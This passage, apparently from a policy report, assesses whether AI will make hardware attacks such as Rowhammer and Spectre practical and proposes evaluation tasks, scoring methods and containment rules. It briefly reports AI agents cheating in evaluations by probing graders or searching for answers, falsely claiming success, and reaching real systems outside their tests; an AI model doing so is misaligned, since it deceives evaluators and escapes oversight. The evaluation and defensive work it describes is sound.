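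| AI makes both ten times cheaper | $200,000 | $5,000 ÷ 0.5 = $10,000 | Software |
| Hardware ten times cheaper, software five times harder | $200,000 | $250,000 ÷ 0.5 = $500,000 | Hardware |

Hardware attacks start out 20 times as expensive per success as software attacks. If only hardware attacks become ten times cheaper, they are still twice as expensive, and if both become cheaper by the same factor, the ratio stays at 20. But after a tenfold drop in the cost of hardware attacks alone, software attacks only have to become slightly more than twice as expensive for hardware to be the cheaper route. The attacker's choice therefore depends as much on software security as on progress with hardware attacks.

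A study of conventional attacks suggests that a tenfold saving is also a lot to expect. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), ten security experts at Google estimated what it would cost to repeat thirteen major attacks without AI. The most expensive phase was weaponization, roughly the preparation of malware and exploits, at about 36 percent of the cost on average. If AI made that phase free and changed nothing else, the attack would still cost about 64 percent as much as before.

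If AI can't reduce a step that takes a tenth of an attack's total time or money, it can cut that total by at most a factor of ten. A hardware attack could easily have such a step, for example buying matching machines to practice on or waiting for long runs to finish.

The model assumes that each attempt starts from scratch, but an attacker who has developed an exploit once can try it on many similar machines. Reuse favors software exploits, which often work on every computer with the same version of a program, and hardware attacks on uniform cloud servers. It helps little with Rowhammer attacks on home computers.

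### Criminals, state agencies and cloud customers

Most criminals want money from many victims and have little reason to care which kind of flaw they use. The simple model is probably close to the truth for them, and under that model software attacks are the better choice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* predicts that average criminals will soon have capabilities "that once required nation-state resources", if they do not have them already. Even if this is right, they may not turn to hardware attacks, because the same capabilities would give them better software exploits. In May 2026, Google caught criminals with a probably AI-assisted exploit for a web-based administration tool.

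State agencies have more money and more to lose if someone discovers an operation. Suppose discovery would cost an agency $10 million in lost access and wasted tools, and the chance of discovery per attempt is 30 percent for software and 2 percent for hardware. With the table's original costs, each success would then cost $6.1 million by the software route and $3 million by the hardware route, so the agency would choose hardware even without help from AI.

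These numbers are invented too, but VUSec's attacks on Google's and Amazon's clouds showed that ordinary monitoring can miss a processor leak. The advantage shrinks if the agency first has to break in through software, since the break-in can expose the attack. Operation Triangulation, the iPhone spying campaign, shows that at least one group will pay for a hardware weakness when it needs one. AI would probably help such a group less than it would help a weaker one, though it might let the group attack more targets.

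A cloud customer who attacks other customers faces the fewest of the six obstacles. Renting a virtual machine provides the access, and the servers are much alike. The attacker also has fewer easier alternatives, because breaking out of a virtual machine through software is hard. Mythos Preview failed to build a working exploit for the one such flaw described in Anthropic's April report. The main remaining obstacles are expertise and mitigations, and AI could plausibly reduce the need for expertise. VUSec spent months on tests and development, so AI could save a good deal of expert time. Large cloud companies can fix their servers quickly, as Google did, but smaller ones may not have the same defenses.

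In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a customer's memory so that even the server's operator should not be able to read it. The operator already controls the software outside the protected area, so the customer has only the hardware to keep the operator out. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports an attack on three of these systems, two from Intel and one from AMD. The attacker uses control of the server and an interposer, a device that sits between the memory module and the computer, to replay old encrypted data.

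The obvious attacker here is a dishonest operator, an employee, or a government that can compel the operator to cooperate. An AI agent might help with the analysis but can't install the interposer. A threat model for confidential computing should therefore start with the people who can physically reach the server, while one for ordinary cloud customers should start with anyone who can pay for an account.

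### Old flaws and new defenders

Flaws in memory chips last as long as the machines do. If owners replaced 15 percent of vulnerable machines each year (an invented rate), 44 percent would still be in use after five years and 20 percent after ten. An attacker could then use an AI model from 2031 on memory bought in 2026, so testing today's models is a poor way to estimate the risk over the life of the hardware.

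Processor flaws can also last, even when each published attack gets a fix. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reported the Branch Target Reuse attack more than eight years after Spectre became public.

Defenders can use the same AI as attackers. Intel's *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* says the company is a partner in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs for giving defenders access to advanced models. Defenders also have some advantages, such as a chip designer's access to the full design, which outsiders rarely have. The designer can search it for mistakes before manufacture. A cloud company can also test its own servers without having to hide what it is doing.

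In software, AI may eventually help defenders more than attackers. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by a co-author of Epoch AI's review of Mythos, argues that it will, because the search for flaws has always been short of labor. The author expects a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027, while patches reach users slowly.

For hardware, the transition could last much longer. The EDK II firmware flaw shows that people and organizations can delay the repair of even a fixable flaw close to the hardware. In February 2026 the project ranked the affected part of its code as its most urgent unmaintained package, according to The Hacker News, but the fix for the flaw did not arrive until October. A flaw in the chip itself may have only a workaround, and owners have to accept the slowdown it causes.

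AI therefore seems likely to help defenders most with chips still in development, and attackers most with chips already in use. If software becomes much harder to attack, attackers will also have more reason to consider attacking these installed chips, as in the last row of the table. Protections built into processors could have this effect, and Intel presents its own as a defense against the kinds of software flaws that Mythos Preview finds.

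### Is hardware next?

Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* makes the most detailed case that AI will soon speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities in hardware, as it has in software. Arteris sells tools for checking the security of chip designs, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but it concedes that in May 2026 it knew of no notable hardware vulnerability that an AI model had discovered or exploited. It attributed this partly to a lack of training data, because public chip designs are roughly 10,000 times scarcer than public software.

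Arteris expects AI to overcome this by absorbing the published research, learning from open designs and running huge numbers of experiments. Later evidence supports parts of this argument. The uGen agents did much better when given documents drawn from working attacks, and Mjolnir found real flaws in firmware and hardware code. Arteris also noted that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had found no flaws in UEFI firmware. Google's AI found one the same month, but it was a software bug.

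Arteris' figures are less convincing. It counts 115 vulnerabilities labeled as hardware weaknesses in the US national database in 2020 and 566 in 2025, but more research or better labeling could explain much of the increase. The count also doesn't show how many of the flaws are useful to an attacker.

Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity Must Prepare for AI Driven Hardware Exploitation* (2026) overstates the evidence by describing Calif's exploit as using a vulnerability in Apple's M5 chip, when the flaws were in macOS. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) argues more convincingly that hardware deserves attention because AI systems are themselves targets. Researchers have ruined an image-recognition model by flipping one bit in a graphics card's memory, and no filter on the model's inputs would prevent that. This is a reason to protect the cards, but it doesn't show that AI has made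 the attack easier.

On the other side, TechRadar's August 2026 opinion piece *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* argues that hardware vulnerabilities still demand specialist expertise. That fairly described the attacks published at the time, but it is a risky basis for a forecast, since expertise is what AI supplies best. The stronger reason to doubt that attackers will turn to hardware next is that they don't need to. That would hold even if AI became excellent at hardware attacks, as long as it was also excellent at software attacks.

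The record supports this view for ordinary computers. Attackers have had public code for Spectre since 2018, but there is no confirmed case of them using it, and exploiting software flaws has become easier since then. But the view depends on software staying easy to attack, and it is weaker for clouds and confidential computing, where the easier attacks may be blocked.

A third position is that capability tests are weak evidence of real risk. Rodriguez and colleagues, who ran such tests, point out that a high score on an isolated puzzle doesn't show how AI would change the cost of an attack. Hardware provides good examples. The Blacksmith attack worked on every module in the laboratory but on far fewer of the FLIPPYRAM machines, and the leaked Canvas exploit led to no known attacks.

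This is a good argument against inferring risk directly from laboratory scores. It is a less persuasive reason to stop testing, because the alternative is to wait for incidents, and a processor leak might go unnoticed. A test that measured an attack's cost and success rate on unfamiliar machines would supply the two numbers the choice model needs, although it couldn't show whether anyone wanted to carry out the attack.

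Over the next few years, criminals will most likely keep using software attacks, and the first confirmed AI-assisted hardware attack will most likely happen in a cloud or come from a well-funded group. A sharp fall in the supply of usable software exploits would be a reason to revise this forecast, even without any new hardware result.

### Frameworks and developer thresholds

Rodriguez and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed their framework to find the points where AI would change an attack most. They argue that the main danger is that AI could make slow or expensive steps far faster or cheaper. They reviewed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, as well as other incident records, and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They then looked for bottlenecks, which they define as phases that require at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources.

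The seven are phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection (which targets databases behind websites), attacks on unknown flaws, and cross-site scripting (which puts malicious code into web pages). None of them is a hardware attack, and the thirteen historical cases include no known use of Rowhammer or transient execution. The term "side-channel attack" appears once, without further detail, in a table of techniques that the evaluations cover.

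The selection method explains much of this. One of the three criteria was how often an attack occurs, and hardware attacks have no confirmed cases. Selecting by frequency makes sense for defenders with limited budgets. But if AI let attackers carry out an attack that previously took too many resources, its past frequency would be a poor guide to its future use, and the framework is meant to detect this change. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to update their list as attacks change. They could cover much of the gap by adding one case in which a cloud customer tries to steal a key from another customer on the same machine.

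OpenAI's risk thresholds are broader, but they also fit hardware attacks awkwardly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines a model's capability as "High" if it can either develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems. Most Rowhammer and Spectre attacks would not meet the first condition, because the flaws are known and the attacker must already be running code on the machine. They could count under the second as part of a larger intrusion.

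A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. An AI that adapted a known Rowhammer attack to thousands of different computers might meet neither condition, even though it would have removed one of the main obstacles that the record shows to turning known flaws into working attacks.

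OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model rated High before releasing it, and the risk from a model rated Critical during development as well. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In September 2026 it judged that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

The evidence OpenAI published for that decision came from browsers and operating systems, including a perfect score on ExploitBench, and mentioned no hardware test. The software results alone were enough to trigger the strictest safeguards, which may also reduce hardware misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't say whether any of those requests concerned hardware, so outsiders can't tell how well the refusals cover hardware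 misuse.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its critical levels by analyzing the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifying the minimum capabilities needed. Its cyber category covers help with developing, preparing or carrying out any cyberattack, which is broad enough to include hardware attacks. The April 2026 version added lower warning levels for some other risks but not for cyber.

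When a model reaches a capability level, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable partly on "the historical incidence and severity of related events". That history is informative for phishing or ransomware, but the known incidence of hardware attacks is zero, and Google's own cloud monitoring failed to flag VUSec's attacks. Google should therefore give the history of hardware attacks little weight when it judges the risk to cloud customers.

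## Hardware tasks that evaluators should build

Past incidents reveal little about the risk of hardware attacks, so developers have to test what their models can do. No published experiment has tested an AI on real machines chosen by someone outside the research team, although the variety of machines is one of the main obstacles for attackers. The five tasks below would help fill that gap without going as far as building a usable attack.

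### Five tasks

| Task | Status | Stage | Bottleneck it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: judge from published material whether a machine is affected | Proposal | None, preparation only | Expertise, variety of machines |
| Confirmation: show a long-public effect on retired, isolated equipment | Established for transient execution on a small scale, proposal for Rowhammer | First | Expertise, unreliable results |
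| Transfer: repeat that on a second, different machine | Proposal | First, under one of the third stage's conditions | Variety of machines |
| Mitigation: check whether a defense works | Proposal | First, with the defense on or off | Mitigations |
| Planted flaws: find mistakes put into an open or simulated chip | Established practice | None | Expertise |

In the documents task, the agent gets a description of a computer, along with vendor bulletins and research papers. It answers "affected", "not affected" or "impossible to tell", and cites its evidence. Experts write the answer key in advance. The score should count false alarms and false reassurance separately, because false reassurance is the more serious mistake for an administrator. The right answer to some cases should be "impossible to tell". For example, AMD's bulletin on Interrupt Injection did not name a Linux version that contained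 the fix, so an agent that has only the bulletin and a version number should give that answer. This task needs no special equipment and carries little risk.

The confirmation task uses an effect that has been public for years, on a machine no longer in use. A separate program, which the agent can't change, checks whether the effect occurred. To test for a leak, the program plants a new random value in each run and hides it from the agent. Some machines should be ones where experts have found no effect, so that an agent can't score well by always reporting success. The task ends once the agent has shown the effect, and doesn't require it to take control of the machine or obtain any secret that matters.

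In the transfer task, someone outside the team picks further machines with different processors or memory. The main score is the share of machines on which the agent succeeds, counting every failure. Evaluators should also compare the effort each machine takes with the effort the original took. If the original took 20 hours and the next one takes two, the agent has reused most of its work, but if the next one also takes 20, hardware variety is still a serious obstacle. Experts should then test the machines on which the agent failed, to help determine whether its tools were weak or the memory was resistant. FLIPPYRAM often couldn't distinguish between the two.

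For the mitigation task, evaluators turn a defense on in some machines and off in others. In a few, they leave it apparently on but not working. The agent has to find out whether the known effect still occurs, which the evaluators already know. They don't ask the agent to look for a new way around the defense. That makes the task much safer, but a high score then doesn't measure whether the model could defeat a working defense. A correct "no effect" also doesn't prove that the defense would stop a better attack, as the early tests of DDR4 memory showed.

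Tasks with planted flaws have the longest history. The organizers of HackTheSilicon have run 15 competitions with more than 1,600 participants, according to Rostami and colleagues, and base the planted flaws on real ones with advice from industry. A related benchmark, *HWE-Bench* (2026), uses 417 real bugs from six open hardware projects and checks each repair by running it. The best agent fixed 70.7 percent of the bugs overall, including more than 90 percent of those in small processor cores but under 65 percent of those in complex chips. New tasks should therefore use complex designs to stay difficult for long.

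The grading in HWRE-Bench is a good model for this task. An agent writes a test program that must accept the correct design and reject every faulty version, including some whose faults the agent has not seen. In 26 of the 29 valid runs that failed on one chip, the program missed at least one of these hidden faults. Only four rejected the correct design. Zhou and colleagues also check the grader itself before they use a task. A reference solution must get full marks, while an empty answer, a copy of the supplied circuit and a set of memorized answers to the public tests must get zero.

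Evaluators could use a similar control for the tasks on real machines by running the published test code unchanged. If that code already works on a machine, an agent that succeeds there has added little.

Three of the tasks proposed here go further than HWRE-Bench, which leaves out side channels and commercial chips because hardware reverse engineering can help attackers as well as defenders. The argument for including these tasks is that evaluators need real hardware to learn how an AI copes with real noise and unfamiliar parts, and that code for the effects has been public for years. The main danger is that records of successful transfers could show others how to adapt an attack. That is a good reason to restrict access to the records, but a weaker reason not to run the tasks.

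None of these tasks tests prior access or easier alternatives, which are also among the six causes of delay. Evaluators can get some evidence on alternatives by comparing the costs in these tasks with the costs in software tests.

### Measuring success

An agent that succeeds once may have been lucky, so each task needs repeated runs. Suppose it succeeds in 7 runs out of 10. The observed rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could be quite different. A common way to express this is the Wilson 95 percent interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96:

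(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 10, the interval is centered at 0.645 and extends 0.248 in each direction, from roughly 40 to 89 percent, so the agent might fail more often than it succeeds. With 70 successes in 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 60 and 78 percent.

Comparisons need even more runs. Suppose people with AI succeed in 7 of 10 attempts and people without it succeed in 3 of 10. A gap at least that large would appear about 18 percent of the time even if the AI made no difference.

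The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and alike. Ten runs on one computer measure how reliably the method works on that computer. One run on each of ten computers gives some idea of how widely the method works, but only for computers like those ten. A report should therefore state the number of runs and the number of computers separately, so that readers don't mistake thirty runs on three computers for tests of thirty computers.

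Evaluators should score false claims of success separately. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 50 runs and reports each success, but also claims success in 10 of the 20 failed runs. Its success rate is 60 percent, but a user who trusted its reports would count 40 successes, a quarter of them false. The single agent in the uGen experiment made this kind of mistake.

Some false successes are harder to spot because the agent reached the right answer by a forbidden method. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it tested for such behavior tried it at least sometimes, for example by searching the internet for solutions or probing the grading software. When asked afterwards, models described their behavior as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses an automated monitor and reads the records by hand before publishing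 capability results. One of the most persistent cases of cheating it found was in a test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. An agent could face the same pressure to cheat on a machine where the hardware effect doesn't occur, so the instructions should say plainly that "no effect" may be the right answer.

### Cost, time and expert help

The cost per success should include the failed runs and the equipment as well as the model, because an attacker would have to pay for all of them.

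Elapsed time includes the time the agent spends reading, writing and deciding, which better models may shorten, and the time the machine spends running tests, which may hardly change. If a task takes 20 hours and 15 of those are machine time, a model that thinks ten times faster cuts the total only to 15.5 hours. Recording both would show whether expertise or slow hardware is the bottleneck.

Expert help is easy to undercount. Someone may spend days preparing instructions and tools before the first official run, then restart a frozen machine during it. Evaluators should record these hours and report results for fixed allowances of help, such as none, one hour and eight hours. They should also describe the help, because anyone can restart a machine, but telling the agent that it has misread its measurements supplies the skill being tested.

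### Comparing people with and without AI

Measuring uplift requires a comparison with people working without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and AI working alone. Hardware tests should use the same four groups and add experts with AI, since well-funded attackers already have experts.

The closest example in cybersecurity is a study by the research organization RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly gave half of 157 people access to AI, then set them all software and network challenges. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI, and most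 of the differences were too small to rule out chance. Novices gained most on the opening questions, so AI may mainly have helped them get started.

Among those who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, though this difference was not statistically significant either. Comparing only finishers can also mislead. If AI helps weaker participants finish when they would otherwise have failed, their slow times lower the AI group's average speed. Reporting the share of all participants who have finished after each hour avoids this problem.

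These results quickly became dated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents built on models available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. People using 2025 chatbots had mostly failed the harder challenges in eight hours. A hardware study should therefore keep its unaided human results, which go out of date slowly, and rerun the AI groups with each important new model.

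*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, answer format and tools, which is sensible here too. It also recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That suits a general measure of intelligence, but most such adults would never attempt a hardware attack. Novices who can program and have used Linux, but have no experience with hardware security, would be more useful.

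Experts are the harder group to recruit because so few people do this work. Detecting a rise in success from 40 to 60 percent takes about 95 people in each group, under the usual assumptions. A hardware study is unlikely to recruit that many experts, so comparisons with experts can detect only very large differences. Evaluators can partly make up for this by having a few experts each do several tasks and recording their times in detail.

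*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks for the number of participants in any human comparison, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and the conditions they worked under. A report without a human comparison should explain why. Hardware evaluators could adopt these rules almost unchanged.

### How the scores can mislead

Published solutions may be in a model's training data, so evaluators usually write new test material. Zhou and colleagues build their circuits from adjustable templates so that they can produce new versions. But new material can be too simple. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that one software benchmark with original programs has all of its protection logic in 376 lines of code. Altering a public chip design also helps somewhat. When Rostami and colleagues applied their rewriting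 to only a tenth of its full extent, the share of correct reports fell by about half. However, such alterations can also distract a model that understands the design, so original circuits are better when evaluators have the resources to build them.

Nobody can keep the published solutions for Rowhammer and Spectre out of training data. Real attackers can read the same papers, so this is less of a problem than it seems. The test only has to distinguish adapting public work from repeating it, and the transfer task and running the published code unchanged are meant to do this.

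Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Half of the RAND participants with AI access had requests refused, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. In HWRE-Bench, a provider's filters stopped none of the 10 runs that used earlier wordings of one task, but 7 of the 34 that used the later wording and its variants. Suppose filters stop 3 of 10 runs and the agent succeeds in 5 of the other 7. Its success rate is 71 percent in the runs that weren't stopped and 50 percent overall. The first rate is a better measure of what the model can do, and the second of what a user gets from the product. Developers should report both, and measure ability on a version without the filters.

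Simulators are cheap and easy to reset, but they usually leave out heat, electrical noise and differences between individual chips, which are a large part of the difficulty of Rowhammer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. In this randomized trial, 153 people worked with either AI or only the internet. The models did well on written biology tests, yet 5.2 percent of the people with AI completed the whole set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the others. Those percentages represent only about four and five people, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the models are now old. The result is still a good reason for evaluators to run some tasks both in simulation and on real hardware and publish the difference.

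Too little computing time makes a capable model look weak. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures computing time in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. About 8 percent of AISI's narrow cyber tasks were solved only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. When the limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the tasks that one recent model could complete with 80 percent reliability went from those that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes to those that would take about four hours. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of results at different token limits.

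Hardware tests need to plot success against machine time as well as tokens. VUSec's attack on Google's cloud took 14.2 hours on average, so many of its successful runs would probably have failed under an eight-hour limit. AISI suspects that extra computing helps less when feedback is missing, delayed or noisy, as it often is with hardware. If so, another week on the machine could help more than another 10 million tokens.

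Tasks can also be too short. The longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours, and by May 2026 the best models succeeded on the longest tasks almost every time, so the suite could no longer measure their limits. A hardware suite should include some work that takes experts days or weeks.

### When to change a threat model

Evaluators should decide what results would change their minds before they see any. One possible rule is to treat the variety of machines as a much weaker obstacle if an agent succeeds on at least 15 of 20 machines that the team did not choose, with no more than an hour of expert help on each. The Wilson interval for 15 out of 20 is 53 to 89 percent, so the true rate for similar machines would probably be above half. A cautious developer might set a lower threshold for success.

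| Result | Effect on the threat model |
|---|---|
| An agent shows a known effect on most machines it has not seen before, with little help | Assume that attackers can adapt public methods to more machines |
| Novices with AI match unaided experts on the transfer task | Include less skilled attackers |
| Expert hours fall sharply on a type of server that clouds use widely | Raise the estimated risk from cloud customers |
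| An agent confirms the effect on a machine where the public code already works | None |
| An agent finds most planted flaws in an altered public design | None until it does so in an original design |
| An agent fails in a few short runs, or filters stop many runs | None, and repeat the test |

The server result deserves attention even if the agent does badly on varied home computers, because cloud servers are so alike.

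Failures are weak evidence unless there are many of them. With no successes in ten runs, the same formula gives a true success rate anywhere from zero to 28 percent. Attackers can try again, so a success rate of one in ten might be enough if failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed.

Even excellent scores would not show that attackers are about to switch to hardware. These tasks end once the hardware effect is shown, so their cost is only a minimum for the cost of a complete attack. Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each. If showing a bit flip on an unfamiliar computer costs more than that, an attacker who wants control of an ordinary PC should still prefer software. If it costs $20, we can't tell which attack is cheaper, because turning the flip into control might cost far more.

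### Keeping the tests contained

In 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached real systems they should not have touched, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*. Hardware tests are easier to contain in one way, because each runs on a particular machine that somebody can unplug.

Evaluators should own every machine they test. Rented cloud servers are unsuitable, even with a contract, unless the provider agrees and no other customer is on the same hardware. The machines should have no network connection or wireless hardware and hold no personal data or working passwords. Every secret should be a dummy value that gives access to nothing. No task should involve a third party's computer, account or data.

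The strongest models run in their developers' data centers, so an agent that uses one can't work on a completely disconnected machine. A relay can connect the model to the test machine if it passes only commands and results and has no other route to the internet. Anthropic recommends checking every possible internet connection before an evaluation begins, monitoring the records in real time and telling the model which systems are in scope. Outside contractors need the same checks. A person should also be able to cut the power to the test machine without going through the software the agent is using.

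### What to publish

Evaluators should publish what each task measures, how they scored it, the number and type of machines, every success rate with its uncertainty interval, and the costs. They should withhold working code, reference solutions and full records of successful runs, and show them only to reviewers who need them to check the results. Withholding this material also keeps the test useful, because published solutions end up in the training data of later models.

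An agent might accidentally find something new, such as a defense that fails on a machine where people thought it worked. The team should then stop that line of testing, tell the manufacturer and agree on a publication date. The rules should specify in advance who makes that decision, because a developer about to release a model may have reasons to hurry or delay.

A recent case in cryptography offers a precedent. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did tell the public that the newer post-quantum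 standards do not share the weaknesses and that organizations should move to those standards faster.

Hardware evaluators could divide their findings in the same way, publishing who is affected and what owners can do while withholding the method. They have less reason to hide the dates, at least for effects that have been public for years. But the precedent fits hardware imperfectly, because users of weak cryptography can switch to a replacement, while the owner of a flawed memory module may only be able to buy another, which might have the same flaw. Early disclosure therefore helps these owners less, and evaluators have reason to withhold the method for longer.

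Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses in the joint statement are, and a developer could use similar language to make a minor finding sound important or a serious one sound harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A developer that restricts a hardware result should therefore share it with at least one independent team that can repeat it on its own machines, and set a date for reconsidering what to release.
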